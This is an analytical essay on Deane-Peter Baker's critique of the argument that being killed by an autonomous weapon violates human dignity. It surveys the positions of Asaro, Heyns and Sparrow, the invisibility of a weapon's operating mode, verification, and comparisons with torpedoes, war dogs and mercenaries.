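# Deane-Peter Baker's critique of the human dignity objection to autonomous weapons

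## The claim that being killed by a machine violates human dignity

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Official documents often use the name lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS; campaigners prefer killer robots. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and by 2018 26 states supported a ban. One argument for a ban is the dignity objection: letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, even if the law of war permits an attack on that person and the machine makes no mistake. The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker thinks this a poor foundation for rules of war. He set out his doubts in 2018 in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for The Strategy Bridge, and came back to dignity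 in his 2022 book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*

Baker is Professor of Ethics at UNSW Canberra, the academic partner of the Australian Defence Force Academy, and directs a military ethics laboratory there. According to UNSW's profile, *Professor Deane-Peter Baker*, he served on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons. He also convened the Canberra Group, which wrote guiding principles for developing and using autonomous weapons. In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, awarded a team led by Baker a multi-million dollar contract in its ASIMOV programme. The programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military use of autonomy is and how ready a given system is for that use.

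### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and attack targets without human intervention. The user gives the weapon a technical description of a kind of target, such as the signature of a certain type of armoured vehicle, along with an area and a period of operation. The weapon attacks when its sensors register a match. When activating it, the user does not know which vehicle it will hit, or exactly where or when. With a remote-controlled weapon, a person chooses the specific vehicle, place and moment.

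As Asaro (2012) points out in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Predator and Reaper drones therefore fall outside the definition because people still make every targeting and firing decision. Some weapons in service do meet it, including, according to the ICRC, defences that shoot down missiles and rockets headed for a ship or base, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. The defensive systems target objects, and as of 2018 the ICRC knew of no deployed sentry gun that fired without remote authorisation from a human. The dignity objection applies most strongly to weapons that would target people directly.

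Some definitions of autonomous weapons exclude those that pick their own targets but remain under enough human control. For example, Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that Human Rights Watch in 2014 spoke of weapons that would fire "without meaningful human control". In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch describes systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs, which is close to the definition used here. The difference matters because several people who raise the dignity objection have in mind only weapons that lack meaningful human control.

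### Why better technology cannot answer the objection

Baker starts from the ICRC's division of the ethical objections into two kinds, one of which rests on the limits of technology. The law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. A critic may doubt that software can recognise a soldier in the act of surrendering, or judge a target's military value. Such doubts depend on what the machine can do and where it is used. Baker grants that someone might never trust a machine to pick out individual fighters in a crowded city, but he finds it much easier to imagine one that defends a warship against strike aircraft while staying within the law.

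Objections of the other kind apply regardless of what the machine can do. The ICRC lists three main concerns: that no human could uphold moral responsibility for the killing, that it would undermine the dignity of the people under attack, and that greater distance from the battlefield would make violence easier. Baker thinks the concern about dignity deserves the most attention.

Making the machines more accurate does not answer the dignity objection, because the objector has already conceded their accuracy. Even if the weapon made no errors and killed only lawful targets, no human being would have decided on each particular death. The benchmarks that Baker's team is developing for DARPA could not resolve the objection either, since they concern how well a system performs. The ICRC describes the concern as one about process as well as results, and contrasts it with earlier debates over weapons,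 which dealt with effects such as landmine injuries.

This is a considerable advantage for advocates of a ban. Paul Scharre (2018), in *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war*, warns that the pace of change is a major problem for any ban based on the current state of technology, because opponents can always reply that machines may someday outperform humans. Bernhard Koch, writing in 2024 in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, says the dignity argument is prominent because it yields a categorical prohibition that remains valid when the technology changes.

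This advantage also commits the objection's defenders to supporting a ban even when the machines would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, because the objection is meant to hold however good the machines become.

### Three arguments for the objection

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, separates an empirical question from a moral one. The empirical question is whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well; the moral question is whether it ought to make them at all. Asaro's answer to the moral question runs roughly as follows:

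1. Killing a person is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. Nothing can guarantee that a killing is not arbitrary unless a human being has considered that killing and takes responsibility for it.
3. An autonomous weapon starts to use lethal force without any such consideration.
4. So killing by autonomous weapon is illegitimate, and a treaty should forbid it.

Asaro devotes most of his effort to the second step. He argues that the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, require interpretation. For example, under ICRC guidance, a soldier deciding whether a civilian has joined the fighting and so lost protection from attack must judge whether the civilian's act does enough military harm, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether it is designed to help one side against the other. Asaro considers human interpretation part of what a system of justice is, as when due process lets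 a defendant question whether a rule fits the case. He also holds that a commander may delegate authority only to another responsible person, and that a poorly trained operator who approves targets from a list, with no time to think, "may be no better than an automaton". If software became better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers.

A "guarantee" is a demanding standard, since human control does not guarantee a considered killing either, as Asaro's own example of the hurried operator shows. Dignity also has only a small part in the 2012 article's argument. It appears in the conclusion, alongside morality, justice and law, where Asaro writes that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". He gave it a larger part in a 2014 talk. According to Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity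 and International Law*, Asaro argued there that people deserve respect before anyone deprives them of their rights, and that those who die deserve a valid reason for their deaths. In his view, an algorithm's calculation cannot meet that demand because it is "locked in" and leaves no room for moral growth.

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer at the University of Pretoria, brought autonomous weapons before the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 as special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Dignity is far more central to his case than to Asaro's, and he makes separate arguments about policing and war. Both concern what he calls fully autonomous weapons, those without meaningful human control.

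In *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems (AWS) during domestic law enforcement* (2016), Heyns concludes that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. Police officers, unlike soldiers, have a duty to protect the public. Human rights law lets them use deadly force only when there is no other way to save a life, so someone has to judge whether it is justified against a particular person at a particular moment. In *Autonomous weapon systems: A threat to human dignity?* (2018), the philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop quotes Heyns calling the use of force by fully autonomous weapons in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Heyns says that death by algorithm treats people like "pests or objects".

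War is the harder case for him, because its law lets commanders target whole categories of people, enemy soldiers above all, without showing that any one of them poses an immediate threat. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, nevertheless extends the argument to soldiers:

1. A person whom the law permits an enemy to kill still has a right to dignity.
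2. Dignity entitles each person to treatment as a separate and irreplaceable individual, and never as a mere object.
3. A fully autonomous weapon applies a rule that people fixed beforehand, for hypothetical cases, and no human weighs the death of the particular person.
4. So the weapon reduces that person to an object for destruction, which violates the right to dignity.

Heyns compares the third step with a mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies object when a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, because no judge then considers the individual defendant. He also argues that autonomous weapons remove the possibility of mercy. In war today, the law must allow an attack and a human being must think it warranted. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified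 him for a medal. An autonomous weapon removes the requirement for human judgment. Heyns concedes that targets in modern warfare often have no real chance of appealing to anyone's humanity, but he argues that until now the hope has never been wholly excluded. This claim is weaker than the comparison with the death penalty, and its force depends largely on how much a remote hope is worth.

Heyns is also concerned about the dignity of the side that deploys the weapon, since people in whose name machines kill lose the chance to make a moral choice and answer for it. He accepts that a prohibition might lead to deaths that better targeting would have prevented, but replies that human rights law forbids torture on principle, even where torture could save lives.

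Heyns does not condemn every weapon that meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. He imagines a military commander in a building with civilians. Bombing the building might be lawful, but a machine that could enter and attack only the commander would spare the civilians. Heyns thinks this machine could count as under meaningful human control, because a human identified the target and the machine strikes soon after release in a confined space. He would still want to know how likely armies were to misuse it elsewhere.

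Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn's 2013 argument is the shortest, and it draws on Immanuel Kant. Kant held that things have a price and can be replaced by an equivalent, while rational beings have dignity, which has no equivalent, so nobody may use them merely as things. In a passage that Pop quotes, Johnson and Axinn argue that to programme a robot to kill a human is "to treat a rational being as if it were merely ...". They do not count accidental deaths caused by machines as violations, because they locate the wrong in someone's decision to have a machine kill. On this account, the people who write and approve the programme commit the wrong. The argument depends on the claim that programming a machine to kill someone treats that person as an object in a way that aiming a rifle does not. Johnson and Axinn assert this more than they show it, at least in the passage that later writers cite.

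Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, treats Asaro as the clearest proponent of an argument found in most of this literature. The argument is that using these weapons without meaningful human control violates human dignity, so it is morally wrong and should therefore be illegal. A critic can deny the violation or, as Baker does in the 2018 essay, grant it and question whether it is a good basis for law. Baker is replying to the ICRC's summary of the debate and names neither Heyns nor Asaro, although the ICRC cites both.

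### Two senses of dignity

All of these arguments depend on what dignity is, and the word has at least two senses. Sharkey illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt. People say that the concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, and also that every human being has a dignity that nobody can take away. Both statements seem true, but they can be true together only if "dignity" means something different in each.

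In one sense, dignity is a worth that every human has equally and cannot lose. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 uses the word in this sense, as does the German constitution, whose first article calls dignity inviolable. Baker also uses this sense when he borrows the phrase "unearned worth or status of humans" from the philosopher Remy Debes. In the other sense, dignity is a condition that treatment can degrade or restore. Contempt, humiliation and exclusion damage it, and people can have more or less of it at different times.

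The meaning of the dignity objection depends on which sense of dignity is used. If dignity is a worth that nobody can lose, no weapon can destroy it, and to "violate" it can only mean to act without the respect it calls for. In Koch's Kantian version of the problem, dignity belongs to the human being as a member of an intelligible order, but our actions affect only the physical human being, so the bearer of dignity is apparently unaffected. A defender of the objection then has to explain what respect requires of someone who is about to kill, which measuring the victim's suffering would not settle. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, thinks the answer may be largely a matter of convention.

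If dignity is a condition that treatment can degrade, facts about the victim do matter, and they pose a problem for the objection. A soldier killed by a missile without warning feels no humiliation and may never learn what launched it. Heyns replies that knowing beforehand that one may die in this way already affects the dignity of everyone at risk. On this view, the harm occurs before death and depends on what people at risk know or believe about the weapons.

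## Baker's argument that the violation would usually be invisible

In his 2018 essay for The Strategy Bridge, Baker's stated goal is only to show how awkward the dignity objection is, not to refute it. He remarks that nobody has convincingly explained how autonomous weapons violate dignity in a way that other weapons do not, but he does not develop the comparison. He accepts for the sake of argument that the violation is real and asks what would follow in practice.

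His answer starts from a prediction about what armed forces will want. Baker expects them to prefer optionally autonomous systems, which can operate autonomously but which a human can also control remotely, to weapons that are always autonomous. The argument runs:

1. Armed forces will generally prefer optionally autonomous systems.
2. When such a system kills someone, outside observers will find it difficult or impossible to tell which mode it was in.
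3. So even if killing in autonomous mode violates human dignity, the violation will often, perhaps usually, be invisible to outsiders.
4. An invisible wrong is a poor basis for regulating violence in war.
5. So the dignity objection is a poor basis for regulating autonomous weapons.

### The same killing in two modes

Suppose an armed drone is circling over a road behind enemy lines, where a soldier is loading shells into a truck. In one version, an operator at a distant base watches the soldier on a screen, decides that the attack is lawful and worth making, and fires a missile. In the other, the operator switched the drone to autonomous mode an hour ago and is now doing something else. The software matches the truck and the soldier to its target description and fires the same missile from the same height. The soldier dies at the same moment in both versions, and the crater and missile fragments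 are identical.

The soldier learns nothing in either case. Other soldiers nearby may have heard the aircraft or filmed the explosion, but they cannot tell who or what chose the target. An investigator who arrives the next day may identify the missile, and from it the state that fired it, but will find no trace of which mode was used. According to Baker, only the person who set the switch knows. If the dignity objection is right, the enemy wronged the soldier in only one version, and everyone else must say that the soldier's dignity "might have been violated, but we just do not know".

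Baker somewhat overstates the secrecy. The operator's commander would often know which mode the aircraft was in, and so would the technicians who download its data. Outsiders may also have clues, because remote control usually needs a radio link, which an enemy can sometimes detect. If jamming has blocked every such link for hours and the aircraft still hits moving targets, its software is probably choosing them. But a link proves little, because an aircraft can send video to its base while operating autonomously.

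Baker offers no evidence for his prediction about what armed forces will prefer, but it is plausible. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that many warships carry against incoming missiles, can already fire automatically or wait for an order from the crew. Commanders have reason to want the same choice in other weapons, so that they can use remote control when civilians are close and autonomy when jamming cuts the link. Cheap weapons launched in large swarms are a likely exception, since no army has enough operators to fly each one. Kania (2018) reports in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that in April 2018 the Chinese air force announced a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. If a weapon has no equipment for remote control, its wreckage could reveal this and make a violation visible.

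The problem Baker raises is worse than he suggests, because many defenders of the dignity objection treat the weapon's mode as only a rough guide to whether a violation took place. Asaro's hurried operator shows that remote control does not guarantee respect for the target. Autonomous operation need not be a violation either, as with Heyns's machine that attacks a single commander. In a statement to the CCW's expert group, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned of "nominal" and "performative" human control in current conflicts. Asaro and Heyns care whether a person really considered the attack, which is harder to observe than the mode the weapon was in.

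### What the peeping Tom leaves of the argument

Baker concedes that an undetected violation of dignity is still a violation, just as a peeping Tom who never gets caught has still violated the victim's right to privacy. He argues, more modestly, that invisible violations might be the most common kind and that they are an "uncomfortably ethereal basis" for regulating something as crude as war.

The example damages Baker's argument more than he allows. Many countries criminalize voyeurism although a large share of voyeurs presumably go undetected, and few people would call the law awkward for that reason. So the number of hidden violations cannot by itself make a rule bad.

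War does differ from domestic crime in a way that helps Baker. Police can search a suspected voyeur's phone, but a state suspected of breaking a rule of war usually holds the evidence and can refuse to hand it over. Rules of war also depend partly on reciprocity, because each side is more willing to hold back if it can see the other doing so. If two armies promise to use their aircraft only under remote control and jamming cuts the links, each can keep attacking only by breaking its promise, and neither can tell whether the other has done so. Both then have a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. Baker does not develop the point this way, but it fits his demand for rules by which "self-interested states might actually abide", and it gives his complaint about awkwardness some practical content.

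This argument counts against any ban on autonomous operation, whatever the reason for the ban. States might forbid the autonomous mode because software confuses civilians with soldiers, or because nobody could answer for its mistakes, and outsiders would find the mode just as hard to detect. Baker does not consider this objection, and it greatly weakens his argument as a reply to the dignity objection in particular.

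The argument retains some of that force. States worried about civilian deaths can investigate the deaths and punish unlawful attacks without knowing what mode the weapon was in. States worried about dignity have only the mode to regulate, because when an autonomous weapon kills a lawful target without error, nothing else could make the killing wrong.

### Existing rules about hidden facts

The law of armed conflict already contains rules that depend on what an attacker intended or knew. Shelling a market may be a war crime or a mistake, depending partly on whether the gunners were aiming at civilians. The 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew that the harm to civilians would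 be clearly excessive. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part.

Nobody can observe an intention directly, so courts infer it from orders, witnesses and patterns of conduct. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić of crimes that included terrorising the people of Sarajevo. The judges inferred the purpose of spreading terror largely from the nature of the sniping and shelling, which had gone on for nearly two years. So a rule can be workable even when it depends on a fact that nobody can see at the scene of an attack.

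But they do not fully answer Baker. A campaign to terrorise civilians leaves many dead civilians, and the choice of victims is evidence of its purpose, whereas a policy of attacking lawful targets in autonomous mode need not leave any unusual pattern among the dead. Investigators might notice that an army was making more simultaneous attacks than its operators could have handled, but they could rarely tell which deaths involved no human decision.

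States have also accepted at least one major ban that they could not verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme after joining it. That history supports Baker's warning about what states do when nobody can check on them. Yet governments responded by looking for ways to strengthen the treaty, including inspections, and hardly anyone concluded that the ban had been a mistake.

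### Whether records or inspections could reveal the mode

The invisibility Baker describes results partly from how engineers build the weapons. An aircraft could keep a sealed record of every change of mode and every command to fire. An operator who approved an attack could sign the command with a personal cryptographic key, which would make it hard to add an approval afterwards. The state could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each record with a neutral body soon after the flight. The fingerprint would disclose nothing about the mission, but investigators could use it to check that nobody had altered the record if an inquiry later demanded it.

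Such a system would make cheating harder without ruling it out. The state being investigated would have built the recorder, and might have programmed it to produce false approvals. The state might also say that the enemy had shot down the aircraft and destroyed the record, or refuse to release footage that showed how good its sensors were. An accurate record could show that someone had pressed a button, how long the operator had looked at the target, and how many other attacks the operator approved in the same minute. The timing and number of approvals would help investigators expose merely nominal control, but even an accurate record would not show whether the operator had thought about the target as a person.

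Inspectors could also examine the weapons in advance, but whether this helps depends on what a treaty forbids. If it forbids only the use of the autonomous mode, a weapon that has the mode is still legal. If it forbids possessing any weapon that can attack people without a human command, it no longer matters which mode was used in a particular attack. Baker's argument therefore bears mainly on bans on use. The Chinese delegation in Geneva proposed such a ban in April 2018 and, as Kania notes, stressed that it was "limited to use only". An army could evade a ban on possession, however, by installing the forbidden mode in a remote-controlled aircraft with a software update after the inspectors had left.

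Some governments and institutes have at least accepted that compliance should be checkable. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) calls on developers to make AI gradually more "verifiable, regulatable, traceable", though it concerns AI in general. The GCSP statement urged states to consider how to verify compliance with whatever definition of human control they agree on. States have not agreed on a definition in a treaty. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 decided only to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status remains unsettled.

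### Physical harm and the dignity of prisoners

Baker supports the argument from invisibility by claiming that the laws and ethics of war focus almost exclusively on preventing or reducing physical harm and suffering. He describes them as a practical response to a bad situation and says states follow them because they reflect how armies actually fight and win. He takes this view of the just war tradition from Valerie Morkevičius's 2018 book and adds that attempts to build an ethics of war on "exquisite ideals" almost inevitably end in pacifism.

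Morkevičius's *Realist ethics* gives Baker less support on physical harm than on pragmatism. Drawing on Christian, Islamic and Hindu thought, Morkevičius argues that just war thinking originally aimed to shape which uses of force people could regard as moral, rather than to curtail violence, and that it treated some uses of force as obligatory. A tradition with that aim could be thoroughly pragmatic and still be concerned with more than physical harm. The dignity objection also does not lead directly to pacifism, since its defenders would still let human soldiers shoot the enemy. It would lead to pacifism only if their reasoning also condemned the weapons that soldiers already use.

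The Geneva Conventions of 1949 offer a more direct reply. Common Article 3, which appears in all four conventions and sets minimum rules for civil wars, forbids "outrages upon personal dignity, in particular humiliating and degrading treatment". It lists these separately from murder, mutilation, cruel treatment and torture, so the drafters evidently distinguished dignity from bodily safety. The 1977 protocol contains a similar prohibition for wars between states. Since every state has joined the 1949 conventions, a rule about dignity can win wide acceptance.

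The article also shows that the law can deal with wrongs that outsiders do not see. Guards who humiliate prisoners usually do so in private. The abuse at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, became a public scandal in 2004 because guards' photographs of it leaked. Under the International Criminal Court's definition of outrages upon personal dignity, the victim need not be aware of the humiliation, and mistreating a corpse can count.

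But Common Article 3 protects people who are taking no active part in the fighting, including soldiers who have surrendered and those who are sick, wounded or detained. The soldier loading the truck belongs to none of these groups. The drafters put dignity into the rules on how to treat people in an enemy's power, and the dignity objection would extend it to the choice of how to kill people who are still fighting. Prisoners who survive can also testify, and Red Cross delegates can visit them, but when a missile kills a soldier there is no comparable witness to how the enemy chose the target. Common Article 3 is compatible with Baker's phrase "almost exclusively", but it rules out the stronger claim that dignity is foreign to the law of war.

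### How old the idea of dignity is

Baker also thinks the concept of dignity has weaker foundations than its prestige suggests. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, he describes dignity as an idea that people in the contemporary West take for granted. He quotes a 2018 magazine article by Remy Debes, who points out that the word is missing from Magna Carta and the US Constitution. It appears in the English Bill of Rights of 1689, but without its modern moral meaning. Debes finds that campaigners against slavery and for women's suffrage rarely used the word in a moral sense, and he regards the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as the turning point. Baker adds that the modern emphasis on dignity comes largely from Kant.

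Debes's later work mostly agrees on the history of the word. *Dignity*, Debes's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dates the moral meaning to about 1830–1850. Before then, "dignity" mainly meant elevated rank. The entry includes an important early case, the French decree of 1848 that abolished slavery as an assault on human dignity.

However, Baker's own authority, Debes, disagrees with him about Kant. In *Dignity*, a volume published the year before Baker's essay, Debes (2017) rejects the idea that the early modern concept of dignity belonged to Kant. In the encyclopedia he calls the Kantian origin story philosophy's "greatest dogma about dignity" and discusses a rival account that gives more credit to the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf. In 1672, about a century before Kant, Pufendorf observed that a person's last reply to an insult is usually "I am not a Dog but a Man as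 well as yourself". The complaint that death by algorithm treats people like pests relies on much the same thought, so the idea may be older than the current use of the word "dignity".

A concept isn't false or useless just because it is new. Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944, and states adopted a convention against it within four years. Debes's remark that dignity "is yet malleable" gives Baker a better argument. If people cannot agree on what dignity requires, soldiers will struggle to follow a rule based on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Michael Rosen, who sharpens this worry by asking what the Universal Declaration would lose if it called people equal in rights and left out dignity. States could avoid part of the problem with a rule that requires a human decision before each attack on a person and never mentions dignity. Dignity would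 be the reason for the rule, but soldiers would not have to interpret the concept.

### China's silence and dignity outside the West

Baker suggests that some people might object to basing a global rule on such a "distinctly Western and individualistic" idea. As evidence, he says that China's written submissions to the UN experts include essentially all the ethical objections listed by the ICRC except the one about dignity.

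China's main paper from before the essay supports this. In the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), diplomats criticized autonomous weapons without mentioning dignity. They doubted that the weapons could distinguish civilians from soldiers and called them incapable of proportionate decisions. They also worried about accountability and warned that the weapons would make war cheaper and more frequent.

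Strategy, as well as culture, could explain China's silence on dignity. According to Kania, China's April 2018 paper defined lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly. Among other requirements, they had to be impossible to stop once started and had to kill regardless of the target. An aircraft that an operator could recall or switch to remote control would fall outside that definition. A government that wanted to keep such aircraft would have good reason to avoid the dignity objection, which also applies to accurate and controllable weapons. Kania suspects that China was deliberately ambiguous to keep its options open, though she does not discuss its silence on dignity.

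Chinese officials have since used the language of dignity when discussing AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) does not use it, though it asks for human control of weapons and the ability to suspend them at any time. But in its 2022 paper on AI ethics, four years after Baker's essay, China warned that the misuse of AI may undermine "human dignity and equality", according to China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022). That warning was not specifically about killing. China's 1982 constitution also declares the personal dignity of citizens inviolable, but the same article bans insult and libel, which suggests a concern with honour and reputation.

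South Africa is a stronger counterexample. Its 1996 constitution makes human dignity a founding value and gives everyone a right to have their dignity respected and protected. A year earlier, the Constitutional Court had abolished the death penalty for murder, partly on grounds of dignity. Several of the judges drew on *ubuntu*, an African ethical idea that people are persons through their relations with others, so their understanding of dignity was not simply individualist. The 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights also recognises a right to dignity, and the preamble to India's constitution refers to the dignity of the individual.

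These texts make it hard to dismiss dignity as a purely Western concern, even though some of their drafters borrowed from European models and the Universal Declaration. They are much weaker evidence that governments outside the West would accept the dignity objection itself. None of them covers how an army may kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a government could endorse all of them while denying that a human must consider each soldier's death.

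## Whether death by an autonomous weapon differs from death by accepted weapons

Baker's argument that the violation would usually be invisible grants that there is a violation. A more direct reply, which he mentions in the same essay for The Strategy Bridge but does not develop, is to deny that these weapons undermine human worth in a way that others do not. Spelled out, it is a comparison argument:

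1. Killing a lawful target with an accepted weapon, such as an artillery shell or a homing torpedo, does not violate the target's dignity.
2. Some killings by autonomous weapon are like those killings in every way that matters to dignity.
3. If two killings are alike in every way that matters to dignity, either both violate it or neither does.
4. So some killings by autonomous weapon do not violate dignity.

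The conclusion covers only some killings by autonomous weapons, but that is enough to counter an objection that condemns all of them. The third premise is hard to deny, so a defender of the dignity objection has to either find a difference between autonomous and accepted weapons or admit that accepted weapons violate dignity too.

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn says that supporters of a ban need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. He thinks they have struggled to agree on one. The test is stricter than some campaigners need. If they want to ban only weapons that target people, the property doesn't have to cover guns that shoot down missiles, and if they are willing to give up landmines, it can be one that landmines share. Still, the test is a good way to find out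 what a ban based on each proposed property would forbid.

### Torpedoes, artillery and loitering munitions

Baker had described some suitable cases a few months earlier in a September 2018 blog post, *Autonomous Weapons and the Epistemology of Targeting*. The post is about intent and knowledge and never mentions dignity. Human Rights Watch had said that identifying a legitimate target often depends on cues such as tone of voice and body language. Baker points out in response that a sniper cannot hear the target's voice, and that a pilot who bombs an insurgent command post can neither see nor hear the people inside. The ICRC had suggested that people who activate an autonomous weapon may not be applying their intent to each attack, since they do not know the exact target. Baker replies that users of older weapons often do not know the exact target either.

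The Mk 46, a torpedo in service since the early 1960s, homes in on submarines by sound. A helicopter crew may launch one after a fleeting sonar contact. The operator intends it to attack any submarine it detects before it runs down, and if it hits a different enemy submarine from the one on the sonar, Baker writes, "so be it!" In counter-battery fire, a radar tracks incoming shells to locate the enemy's guns, and artillery then bombards that spot. The gunners mean to kill everyone serving those guns, without knowing who is there. The Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, homes in on radio emissions from air defence systems and explodes, though it can also operate with a human in the loop.

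Baker concludes from these cases that critics should not demand more knowledge from users of autonomous weapons than from users of weapons already accepted. He adds that a well-designed autonomous weapon might let commanders be more specific about whom they attack than saturating an area with explosives does.

A conclusion about dignity requires the further premise that respecting a lawful target takes no more thought about that person than the torpedo operator gives to the submarine's crew. Heyns would deny this, since he wants a human being to weigh the death of each particular person. But the torpedo operator, who has considered none of the sailors, also fails Heyns's standard. The cases therefore challenge Heyns's position without showing that the torpedo respects anyone's dignity. Baker observes that nobody has ever accused the torpedo's users of lacking intent, but people may have made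 no such accusation in sixty years because they never considered the question.

Baker's cases also don't fully match the weapons that worry campaigners most. In *Targeting people* (2019), the campaign group Article 36 argues that using autonomous weapons against human beings raises problems of its own, including how and why a person becomes a target. The torpedo and the Harop select submarines and radars, and people die because they are aboard or nearby. Gunners do aim at people, but they choose the place and time themselves, and the shell selects nothing. A drone that hunts infantry both selects its targets and targets people, while each of Baker's cases has only one of these features. Anti-personnel landmines also combine them in a crude way, but most states have joined the 1997 treaty that bans those mines.

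The combination does not obviously matter. A submariner attacked with a torpedo has no better chance of mercy than an infantryman whom a drone recognises by the outline of a rifle. But the drone's software classifies a human being as a thing to destroy and the torpedo's does not, so the complaint about treating people as "pests or objects" fits the drone better.

The Harop is an autonomous weapon when it operates in autonomous mode, so an opponent of such weapons can condemn it too. The Mk 46 arguably meets the definition as well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who calls the concept of an autonomous weapon extremely broad, considers munitions, platforms and operational systems separately. Baker's three cases are all munitions, which strike only once, so they are less helpful for judging a platform that patrols for days and selects one person after another.

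### War dogs and mercenaries

In *The Robot Dogs of War*, Baker (2021) compared autonomous weapons to military working dogs and mercenaries, seeking better comparisons than those from science fiction. He concluded that some of the most common objections to autonomous weapons are overstated, misguided or dependent on circumstances. His 2022 book develops both comparisons.

Special forces train dogs to attack anyone who is armed and send them, usually fitted with cameras, into buildings to find the enemy. The soldiers normally do the killing, but in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* Baker cites an unconfirmed newspaper report that a British dog tore out a gunman's throat in northern Syria in 2018, after its handler sent it into a house from which the patrol was taking fire. Baker knows of no published objection to using dogs as weapons, apart from worries about the animals' welfare.

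The dog is a good test of the dignity objection, whether or not Baker uses it that way. Its handler did not pick out the gunman, and the dog did not understand the value of human life. If the gunman's death was not an affront to his dignity, a weapon need not understand that value to kill someone without affronting their dignity.

But the silence Baker reports has exceptions. In 1552 the friar Bartolomé de las Casas condemned Spanish conquerors for setting dogs on indigenous people, although few of those victims were lawful targets by modern standards. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, published two years before Baker's book, argue explicitly that an army of trained dogs would wrong the soldiers it attacked. The comparison with dogs will not reassure anyone who agrees with them.

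The comparison with mercenaries starts from three complaints that modern philosophers find in Machiavelli: mercenaries are not bloodthirsty enough, they cannot be trusted with power, and they lack a proper motive for fighting or have an improper one. Baker dismisses the first two because a hired soldier who is unwilling to kill may be useless, but that is hardly a moral failing, and national armies are at least as tempted to seize power. The complaint about motive is more interesting here because it seems to apply even more strongly to a machine, which has no motives.

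The fourth chapter of Baker's *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* is called "Motives and Dignity". According to the publisher's summary, Baker considers the challenges of trust, control, motivation and dignity significant but concludes that even together they do not justify a ban. The summary does not include his reasoning about dignity, so the following extension of the mercenary case should not be attributed to him.

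Many people would think badly of a mercenary who shoots a soldier for money, but few would say that the soldier suffered an indignity he would have avoided if a volunteer had shot him. If he suffered no such indignity, a bad or missing motive in the killer does not by itself violate the victim's dignity. Defenders of the dignity objection would probably reply that a mercenary could at least have thought about the victim's life, whereas a machine never can.

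### Respect between persons

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow tries to explain why that matters. He borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel the principle that anything we intentionally do to people, even in war, must be aimed at them as subjects. Soldiers who check whether someone is a combatant acknowledge that this person might have had a right not to be attacked. Sparrow suggests that when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, in some sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

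Sparrow himself sees the weakness in this. Unless the machine is a moral agent, we can treat it as a tool that a commander uses to kill. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know who will die, and soldiers who lay a mine cannot know whom it will kill. If they can still have a relationship of respect with the people they kill, it is unclear why a commander who launches an autonomous weapon could not. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves went further in a 2016 response to *Robots and respect*, calling the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". They added that sending machines would be consistent with respect if soldiers could be expected to kill more civilians than the machines would.

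Sparrow appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is wrong even though the dead feel nothing, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on what a society regards as disrespectful. He thinks most people already see killing by robot as treating the victim like vermin, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to it. He can also explain how a missile fired from an autonomous aircraft could show disrespect when an identical missile from a remotely piloted one does not, because he regards the whole system as the commander's weapon.

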